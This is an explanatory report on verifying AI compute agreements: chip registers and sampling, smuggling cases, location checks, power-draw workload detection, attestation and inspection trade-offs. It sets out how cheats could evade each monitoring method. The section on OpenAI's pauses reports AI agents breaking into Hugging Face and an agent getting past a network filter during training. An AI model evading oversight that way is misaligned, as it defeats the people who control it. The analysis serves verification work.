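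Suppose an owner declares 100,000 chips but has secretly sold 1,000 of them. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, β is 0.05, and

n ≈ 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)) ≈ 300.

Smaller frauds need much larger samples.

| Chips missing from 100,000 | Checks for a 95 per cent chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 2,950 |
| 10 | 25,900 |

Inspectors therefore have to decide how many missing chips matter before they can plan a visit. About 3,200 chips as fast as those in the invented case could reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Inspectors need only 94 checks to detect that 3,200 chips are missing from 100,000. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a single register listed 22 million chips, inspectors would need about 21,000 checks to detect the same shortfall, or about one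 chip in a thousand.

The formula assumes that inspectors can sample from the whole list at once, but in practice they have to travel between sites. Suppose the 100,000 chips are spread evenly over 50 sites and all 1,000 missing chips came from one of them. A team that visits ten sites at random has a 20 per cent chance of visiting that site, however many chips it counts at each. The owner could also move chips from a site that inspectors have already checked to one they have not reached. An agreement would need a ban on transfers during an inspection, or enough inspectors to visit many sites on the same day.

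### Dummy servers

Inspectors also have to recognise when a chip is missing, which a determined cheat can make difficult. In March 2026 US prosecutors accused people linked to Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They allegedly put thousands of dummy servers in the warehouse where the real ones should have been (Fortune, 2026). According to the indictment, two men prepared for a Commerce Department check in December 2025 by using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they then moved to the replicas (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026).

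A December 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news site, found that smugglers who had notice of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached the copies to other machines. Gregory Allen cited the investigation in written testimony to a House committee.

Both accounts suggest that a sticker is poor evidence and that advance notice makes cheating easier. The alleged dummies did not work, so an inspector who asked to see a few of them run a calculation would have exposed them. Attestation is a stronger check. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. During an inspection, the inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the inspector checks the signature against the register. A replica without the key cannot produce a valid signature.

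### Iraq's undeclared programme

Even with genuine chips and a perfectly random sample, inspectors would not know whether the declaration was complete. This gap proved serious in Iraq, which had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it where it should have been. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium. Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had not been entitled to enter.

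Baker records that the older system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The weapons programmes involved were all discovered or ended before they produced a bomb, but Iraq came close, which persuaded governments to strengthen the rules.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states may sign on top of their ordinary safeguards. Those that sign must declare much more, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can ask to visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, and can take swabs that reveal tiny traces of nuclear material. Baker adds that inspectors receive tips from national intelligence agencies, and that the Protocol makes it politically much easier for them to investigate a suspect site.

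Baker counts no known major failure of nuclear safeguards that include an Additional Protocol. This is encouraging, but few attempts to cheat under these rules are known, and a successful one might still be secret. States can also decline to sign the protocol, and states with something to hide have the most reason to decline.

An equivalent for AI would extend declarations beyond chips to cover companies that build servers and fast networking equipment, and new power connections above a certain size. It would also let inspectors visit a suspicious building that nobody has declared.

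### Balancing the books

A country without an advanced chip factory has to get its chips from abroad, which gives inspectors an advantage that the IAEA lacked in Iraq, where the government could enrich its own uranium in secret. If the register starts at the factory, inspectors can add up the chips made, subtract those that owners have declared or scrapped, and look for the rest. They can therefore check whether declarations are complete without having to find a hidden building. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips and their supply chain to searching for secret data centres.

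Journalists have tried a small version of this calculation on Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. Nvidia's own catalogue of Megaspeed's equipment listed about 86,000. An inspector could use a gap like this, of about 50,000 chips, to decide where to go next. It does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of these chips reached China.

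Trade statistics can reveal similar gaps. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with about $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. Countries often record the same shipment differently, so the gap is more useful as a reason to investigate than as a measure of smuggling.

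A register of AI chips set up now would be incomplete from the start, because hundreds of thousands of chips are already unaccounted for. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's AI computing power.

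Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many AI chips had been smuggled into China. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports said had left legal channels, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers reduced this total for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up on the assumption that authorities and journalists had found about a quarter of the smuggling. They considered detection rates from 10 to 80 per cent, drawing partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave a median estimate of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China, where selling the chips is legal, by the number of chips each might sell, and gave about 700,000.

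Other estimates are of a similar size. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated that a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

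Public records show only a tiny fraction of the trade that Epoch AI estimates. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* summarises a search of procurement and shipping records by C4ADS, an American nonprofit. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 chips worth $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, inside larger contracts. Another $13.4 million of Nvidia chips had travelled through Vietnam, India and Malaysia from 2022 to 2025. Some of the shipping records had no weight or freight cost, or listed suspiciously round values. C4ADS found that the largest share of the trade was hidden behind shell companies.

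A finished AI model may also carry traces of undeclared chips. Before training, a computer fills the model with pseudorandom numbers in an order that depends partly on the type of chip, and some of this pattern can survive training. Fakti's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* reports that the American researcher Will Depue used one of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips to reproduce exactly 445 rows of the starting numbers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model. An older H100 did not produce the same numbers. Depue found Blackwell patterns in six models from four Chinese companies, and his method gave the right answer for 24 models whose developers had already named their hardware.

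The method works only on published models. It identifies the type of chip but not how many were used or where they were. A Chinese company might have rented the chips abroad. Now that developers know about the pattern, they can generate the starting numbers on a different machine.

### Hidden data centres

If the records don't account for every chip, someone has to find the missing ones. Wasil and colleagues describe five methods a government can use to look for them without the suspected country's permission, and a way to defeat each method.

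| Method | What it may reveal | How a cheat could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Cooling units, construction, waste heat | Build underground, or release the heat into a large body of water |
| Energy monitoring | A large, unexplained demand for power | Disguise the demand, or build inside a power station |
| Customs data | A surge in chip imports | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
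| Financial intelligence | Large payments for hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Sites and activities invisible from outside | Keep the staff small and tightly controlled |

Anyone cheating has to evade all five checks at once, which is much harder than evading one. For example, moving a data centre underground does not reduce its power demand, and the people who built it still know where it is.

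Researchers already use some of these methods on sites whose owners are not trying very hard to hide them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its map of AI data centres describes searching news and satellite images, then permits and company disclosures. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI also uses land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and pictures of cooling equipment to estimate how much computing a site can do. A secret military site would have no public permits, so these searches are weak evidence of how well the same methods would work against a government.

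The largest sites would be hard to hide. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives the example of Hyperion, a one-gigawatt data centre that Meta plans to build on land almost the size of Manhattan. Smaller sites would be harder to find, though there is no agreed figure for the smallest one an outsider could find. An H100, with its share of the server and the cooling, needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, so the 3,200 chips that could reach the EU threshold in 90 days need about 5 megawatts. That is a two-hundredth of Hyperion's capacity, and many factories use as much.

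Wasil and colleagues concede that energy measurements may detect only large violations, and that a cheat could split the work among several smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart take the risk of splitting seriously because developers are getting better at training one model across many locations. They suggest that groups of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run, and that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

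People who work at a site can reveal what satellites miss. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite three people who received $83 million for reporting Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds. NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to set up a similar programme for reporting chip smuggling. Rewards are less useful in a country that can stop its engineers from contacting anyone abroad, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person.

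### Asking a chip where it is

A trusted server can also help to verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each millisecond of the round trip corresponds to at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the reply but not speed it up, because the signal cannot travel faster than light does in the fibre.

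IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from a Washington think tank, judged this method harder to fake than GPS and precise enough to enforce export rules, although GPS is much more precise. An unsigned briefing, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites 2022 research with a median error of under 100 kilometres, which is easily accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China. The margin is smaller for Hanoi, which is under 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, and the method cannot show which of two buildings in a city holds the chip. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

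The timing of a reply helps locate a chip only if that chip sent the reply. Scher and Thiergart say the main weakness is the chip's secret key. If smugglers extract the key, they can put it in an ordinary computer in Malaysia and have it answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against tampering before anyone relies on them to catch a well-funded government. A commercial smuggler is probably less capable, so location checks may become useful for export controls before they are good enough for a treaty between rivals.

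*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise about a study he and two colleagues did at CSET. They compared physical, video and mail inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. Only physical inspections and timed signals met all four of their criteria, which were being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. Feldgoise acknowledges that timed signals have serious limitations, and CSET recommends combining them with a small number of physical inspections.

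Combining location signals with random inspections could greatly reduce the number of checks needed. Suppose again that 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing, and that another 5,000 send no signal for innocent reasons, such as repairs or a network fault. Signals from the other 94,000 show that they are in the right country, so inspectors have to sample only the 6,000 silent chips. By the sampling formula, 18 random checks give them a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, compared with 300 checks without the signals. If the smugglers have stolen the keys, however, the missing chips will appear among the 94,000 and the 18 checks will not find them.

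A forbidden customer can also use a chip that is in a permitted place. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies get about two-fifths of their AI computing power by renting chips through the cloud. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* describes a November 2026 US rule that limits how much they can rent and requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. A location check cannot enforce the rental limit, because a chip doesn't move when someone rents it. Inspectors need other evidence to establish who is using the chip and for what.

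### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, location checks are close to becoming law. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require them, in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The Senate then included the act in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, November 2026).

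A proposed US act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad, or to monitor their owners' inventories. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in early December 2026 that the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed to keep the measure in the final defence package. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century.

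Soon after the bill appeared, Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued that location tracking did not fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

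Nvidia has since weakened the industry's objection that tracking is infeasible. Eastland reports that Nvidia will require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. But the software runs on the customer's machines, so it may not track chips reliably if the customer tries to falsify the results.

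The wording of the Chip Security Act may matter more than the technology. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version offers on-site audits as only one of several options and calls them "periodic". An owner who knows when an inspector will arrive has time to prepare, as the alleged Supermicro scheme illustrates. The committee's version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. That deadline is realistic, because Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes checks that the government could put in place in about that time. But smugglers will have up to another year, and chips that have already left the country may never get the new mechanism.

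### What a chip count stands for

A chip count is a proxy for what someone could build with the chips, and it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after two years 10,000 chips can do what once needed 90,000. An owner could comply with a fixed cap and still gain the capability that the cap was supposed to prevent.

Estimates of the rate vary widely. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and concluded that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. Over two years, the first rate would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 8, and the second by about 16.

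| Estimate | Gain in one year | Gain in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| Halving every 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| Amodei's figure | 4 times | 16 times |
| Halving every 5 months | 5.3 times | 28 times |

The usual reply is that governments can lower the cap. Baker recommends updating any compute threshold so that it still covers high-risk development as algorithms improve. MIRI similarly expects states to widen the definition of AI compute, because most ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards are too weak to need monitoring now but may need it later.

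This answers the objection in principle, but the burden on chip owners grows over time. To offset a threefold annual gain, a cap of 100,000 chips would have to fall to about 11,000 after two years. Owners would have to give up or switch off 89,000 legally bought chips, many of them in use for harmless work. They would probably resist, and their governments might too.

Verification would also become harder. If 3,200 missing chips mattered at the start, about 360 would matter two years later. Detecting a shortfall of that size in a stock of 100,000 would take about 840 checks, up from 94. A hidden site holding 360 chips would need only about half a megawatt, far too little to stand out in satellite images or national electricity data.

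Limits on chips might slow the improvement in algorithms, since researchers need compute to test new ideas, but nobody knows by how much. Some proposals for halting advanced AI therefore also prohibit certain research, though a few people working on an algorithm would be much harder for an inspector to detect than a rack of undeclared servers.

The right level for a cap depends on a rate that nobody can predict well, so an agreement would need a way to adjust the cap without a new treaty each time. The parties could write a schedule of reductions into the original text, or let a technical body set the cap each year within agreed bounds. If every reduction needed new consent from all the parties, any one of them could block it.

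## Showing what declared chips are running

With a perfect register, an inspector could be sure that 100,000 chips were where their owner had declared them, and still have no idea what they were computing. She may need to check any of four claims about such a site:

1. No training run there has used more than an agreed amount of compute.
2. The chips do only inference.
3. The owner has paused training.
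4. The model that answers users is the one a regulator approved.

Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, says governments might want to check, for example, whether chips are running only inference or whether they are serving a tested model. An inspector can test which model is answering by sampling its answers. It is harder to check that something did not happen, such as training, because the inspector has to account for nearly everything the chips did.

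### How much a cheat has to hide

Take a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the level at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a model. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40 per cent of that, the site performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

It reaches 10^26 FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Over a year, the 100,000 chips can do about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP at this rate, so the owner could complete a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP using only 8 per cent of their time. So an inspector who can explain 90 per cent of the site's work still can't rule out such a run. Scher and Thiergart call the necessary bookkeeping compute accounting. The owner records what every chip did, inspectors test the entries, and the owner then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

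### Logs the owner cannot rewrite

Much of the later work on testing those entries builds on a design from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023).

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip copies whatever part of a model's weights is in the chip's memory. The owner stores the copy, and the chip keeps a hash of it.
2. For every training run, the owner keeps a transcript with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
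3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the hashes and ask for the transcripts that produced those weights.
4. They check that each transcript really leads to the weights, for example by re-running parts of it.

The hash prevents the owner from substituting other weights later, and the random timing prevents the owner from loading compliant ones just before a snapshot.

Inspectors would need to check only a small share of chips. If each chip saves a snapshot about every ten days, as Shavit assumes, checking 60 chips a year from a stock of 100,000 gives a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP within a month of its end. The number is low because such a run occupies at least 4,000 chips for a year, or more chips for a shorter time, and most of them will hold evidence. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the number rises to about 770 a year. Shavit estimated that an agency would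 need about 232 inspectors to catch runs of that size anywhere in the world, compared with the 280 the IAEA had at the time.

The guarantee has a gap near the limit. A snapshot taken before a run crosses the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the owner might have stopped there, so Shavit's figures apply to runs that continue to twice the limit. Inspectors can compensate by setting their own trigger at half the limit.

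A larger weakness is that the owner physically controls the chips. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features, and relies on inspectors to find the damage afterwards. Many older chips lack these features. The firmware also cannot easily distinguish a training job from a climate simulation, so Shavit would exempt some chips at first, and anyone trying to hide a training run would have a reason to use those chips.

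### Running the work again

An inspector who re-runs a declared computation may not get exactly the same result, even if the company did the work honestly. Chips round off numbers as they add them, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions, which changes with the chip and how busy it is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and gave 80 different answers. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes how small rounding differences can build up over a training run until the final weights differ. The inspector therefore needs to allow some margin to avoid accusing honest companies, but a cheat can try to work inside that margin.

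Karvonen and colleagues greatly reduce the margin for inference. A language model gives a score to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The company's server adds pseudorandom noise to these scores and picks the token with the highest result. The noise is generated from a number called a seed, so an inspector who knows the seed can add the same noise to the scores from her own copy of the model. In their tests, her choice would have matched the server's more than 98 per cent of the time. When the two differ, she measures how far the server's token scored below hers after the noise is added. A small gap is probably due to rounding, but many large gaps suggest that a different model wrote the answer.

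The method could tell a model from a compressed copy of itself almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Checking an answer is also often three to five times faster than generating it, because the inspector can feed in the finished text all at once. But on one model, the method worked less well at detecting a slightly higher randomness setting, with nothing else changed, when the company and the inspector used different types of chip.

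This is the best available test of whether users are getting the approved model. It requires a trusted copy of that model, which the company may not want to hand over, and it covers only the answers the inspector samples. The company could pass every test while training a different model on other servers.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle show, without revealing a model's weights, that the model produced an answer, but they are far too slow for this use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a fairly small model.

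### Watching the cables

An inspector who samples the company's records also needs to know that they are complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all the traffic and sends the inspector only the hashes, while the company stores the data. Later the inspector picks hashes at random, and the company must send the matching data to a secure facility that re-runs the work. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record. The device also rewrites the technical labels on each packet of data and evens out the timing, since either could carry a hidden message.

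The device is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would make a secret model harder to get out of the building but would not stop anyone from training one inside. It also depends on guards or cameras to make sure that no data leaves the site through another cable, by radio or on disks that someone carries out.

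Taps inside the building would reveal more. When many chips train a model together, they constantly exchange corrections to its weights. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that this traffic stays on the internal network, so an eavesdropper outside cannot detect it. The volume of traffic is also enormous, and according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), building taps that can keep up with it is still an open problem.

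Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder approach: limiting the speed of the cables. Their example is groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a slow one to everything else. If the slow connection carried one gigabit a second, groups training a trillion-weight model together would need about four and a half hours each time they exchanged corrections, because at two bytes per weight the corrections come to two terabytes. A group producing 100,000 tokens of text a second, at 200 bytes per token including packaging, would use only a sixth of the same connection. A group training alone at the rates above would need 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

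Inspectors could enforce such a limit by examining cables and switches, without seeing any code. But developers keep finding ways to train with less communication, which weakens the limit. If the groups exchange updates only once every few hundred steps, inspectors have to slow the connection further. In this example, they can slow it only about sixfold before users' answers begin to suffer.

### Reading the power supply

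Training and inference draw power in different patterns, so inspectors could try to tell from power use which one a chip is running. The easiest readings to collect come from the chip itself. Rahman and Tajdari, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), read nine standard counters, including temperature and memory use, once a second without slowing the work in progress. Their classifier was about 98 per cent accurate, but it detected the best-disguised training only 43 per cent of the time. A more basic problem is that the owner's software reports the counters and could replay old readings.

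Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip with a probe clamped around its power cable, so they did not have to rely on the owner's software. From five-second recordings, their classifier could distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights.

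The researchers then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. The most successful disguise updated only a small add-on to the model and surrounded the updates with real inference. Their classifier caught this 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, when it had not seen the trick before. Adding a rule that looked for the dip raised the figure to at least 98 per cent. The disguises they tested also cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so a cheat who used them would need more chips or more time.

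In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether a chip was doing anything other than its declared work. This avoids having to recognise every disguise in advance, since an inspector would eventually miss one. He recorded the current while an H200 ran permitted inference or sat idle, and set an alarm for anything that looked different. The alarm caught all 188 episodes of training he had hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and went off wrongly once in 8.8 hours.

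The recordings used to set the alarm level are an obvious target for tampering. When Kimpson slipped 18 five-second stretches of training into the 340 used to set it, the alarm completely missed the best-hidden training and did not go off during honest work. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and occasionally test the alarm with training they know is there.

Kimpson used one chip and a small model. On 100,000 chips, one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors might respond only when thousands of chips raise the alarm together, which should happen during a large undeclared run, but this approach would need testing on a large cluster. Even a correct alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, which could have an innocent explanation.

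Power readings are weaker evidence of how much computing took place. The energy an operation uses depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls. Suppose 100 declared operations could legitimately use anywhere from 80 to 100 units of energy. The owner does them with 80 units and uses the other 20 for 40 hidden operations at half a unit each. The meter shows 100 units, which is consistent with the declared work alone.

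In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this slack on Nvidia's older A100 chips. The table applies their results to the 100,000-chip site, assuming its chips leave the same slack.

| Evidence | Hidden work it could miss, as a share of full capacity | Time to hide 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings alone, worst case | 116 per cent | 10 days |
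| Power readings alone, against a schedule designed to fool them | at least 41 per cent | 28 days or less |
| Power readings plus re-running of declared work and the strictest other conditions | 5.9 per cent | about 6 months |

The worst case exceeds 100 per cent because hidden work can use numbers with fewer bits, which the chip processes faster, though such operations may be less useful for training. Even so, a power meter alone could miss the whole forbidden run. Combining the meter with re-running would at least slow the cheater down.

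### Attestation and a shared data centre

The signatures that identify a chip can also cover its software. As the machine starts, it hashes each program before loading it, and the chip signs the list of hashes. An inspector can then compare them with the hashes of approved programs. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that such features could eventually leave less room for error than any other method.

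Cloud companies already sell attestation to customers who worry about others accessing their data. For a treaty, attestation would have to withstand tampering by a government that owns the building and can take the chips apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the gap between commercial attestation and what a treaty would need is "substantial but is narrowing". China and the United States also have little reason to trust signatures from each other's chips. And an approved program for running models may accept any model, so inspectors also need signed evidence of which weights and data the program used.

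Checking either the hashed traffic or the training transcripts requires somewhere to re-run secret work. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that the two sides verify together, possibly in a neutral country. Each side examines the machines before they go into use. The owner sends in encrypted files, the machines run a check that both sides have approved, and only the result comes out.

Scher and Thiergart call a facility that both sides trust "a tall order," but it could be small. Re-running a thousandth of the work of 100,000 chips takes about 100 chips of the same speed, and two governments that distrust each other can examine 100 chips far more thoroughly than 100,000.

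### Training that consists mostly of inference

Several of these checks assume that training and inference are different activities. Reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to improve reasoning and coding, weakens that assumption. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference, and it often takes most of the compute.

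If 80,000 of the site's chips generated answers to mathematics problems while 20,000 adjusted the weights, a power probe on any of the 80,000 would correctly report inference. The speed limit on cables would hardly affect those chips, because they send out only text, although each new version of the weights would take hours to reach them. The other 20,000 chips could even be in another country. The first site would then be doing only inference while still contributing to a forbidden training run.

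An agreement has to specify which computation counts towards its threshold. If it counted only the computation that adjusts a model's weights, a developer could use several times the limit and remain within the rules. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts synthetic data generation as well as training itself.

The inspector can also check whether the weights on the chips change over time. Reinforcement learning usually works best when the chips that write the answers regularly receive the latest weights. Shavit suggests that snapshots could cover inference as well as training. If a month of snapshots shows the same approved weights throughout, the chips were probably not part of an active reinforcement learning loop. The owner might still be saving the answers to train another model later. To rule that out, the inspector has to know where the answers went, which brings her closer to reading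 customers' conversations.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 is a practical test case for claims that training has paused. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the announcement and described the paused work as training focused on deployment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

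The September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). In *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), the Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents and reported that OpenAI would resume once it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

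METR, an outside research organisation that tests AI models, confirmed some of the background in its own published investigation of the July attack. But nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published a check of either pause, so the public evidence that training stopped seems to consist entirely of OpenAI's statements. Those statements may well be true. A pause is expensive, and many employees would have known if the company had kept training.

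To check the August pause, an inspector would first have needed a definition of what it covered. OpenAI decided which training was focused on deployment and which models were its latest, and it could have continued other training without breaking its commitment. The inspector would also have needed a list of all the sites where OpenAI ran its models, including rented ones.

The inspector would also have needed logs whose hashes OpenAI had given to someone else before the pause began, because a company can write a false log afterwards. Hashes of the weights from the first and last day would have helped only a little, since engineers could have left the original file untouched and trained a copy. She would also have had to account for the chips' time. A site like the one in the example can perform 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP in two weeks, so an unexplained tenth of its work could hide about 5 × 10^24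 FLOP. Electricity use might not have fallen, because the company could have moved the chips to permitted work.

Another difficulty is that the September pause restricted inference according to whether the model used tools, such as a web browser. The chip may do much the same arithmetic either way, so the evidence would be in records of what the model connected to, and those records belonged to OpenAI.

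### Three inspections or seven

The main objection to collecting all this evidence is that proving compliance can also expose weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman used this trade-off to explain why arms control is so rare, and Daley applies it to AI in War on the Rocks. The risk of exposure is greatest when satellites and spies cannot establish compliance and inspectors have to enter places where forbidden and permitted work happen side by side.

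The test-ban talks of early 1963, which ended with underground tests exempt from the treaty, show how this can limit an agreement. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the Americans wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each government would accept, not seismologists' calculations. The Americans saw every extra visit as another chance to find out whether a suspicious tremor had been a bomb, while the Soviets saw it as another chance for foreigners to spy.

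A difference of four visits looks small. If Soviet territory had produced 100 ambiguous tremors a year and one had been a secret test, inspecting three at random would have given a 3 per cent chance of finding it, and inspecting seven a 7 per cent chance. An inspection's value depended on how well the Americans could choose the site and what they could do there. The two sides disagreed about procedures too.

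According to Daley, an inspector at an AI cluster could accidentally learn, among other things, how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. Better analysis software increases this risk, because software that can identify a forbidden run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data, and the rival can store the data until it has better software. The sensors carry the same risk. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have recovered the design and weights of models from the kinds of physical signals these sensors measure.

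### Letting inspectors see less

Negotiators have several replies to this objection. The oldest is managed access, in which the host negotiates what inspectors see, as in a challenge inspection for chemical weapons. At a data centre, the host might cover some equipment while inspectors choose racks at random. Shavit suggests taking the selected chips to a neutral site after removing any storage that holds secrets. Managed access works well for checking serial numbers and finding signs of tampering, but it does not help inspectors learn what the covered machines are computing.

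Another option is to give inspectors only a yes or a no. The shared data centre could examine a full training transcript and report only whether the run stayed below 10^26 FLOP. One answer reveals very little, but a long series reveals more, and Daley warns that even summary reports could show the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments. Less frequent reports would reveal less, but a run that takes 29 days could be over before a monthly report arrives.

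Confidential computing could protect the data while the machine processes it. It encrypts the data in the chip's memory and can be set up to run only programs that both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia's chips already offer a version, but doubt it would withstand an attack by a well-resourced government.

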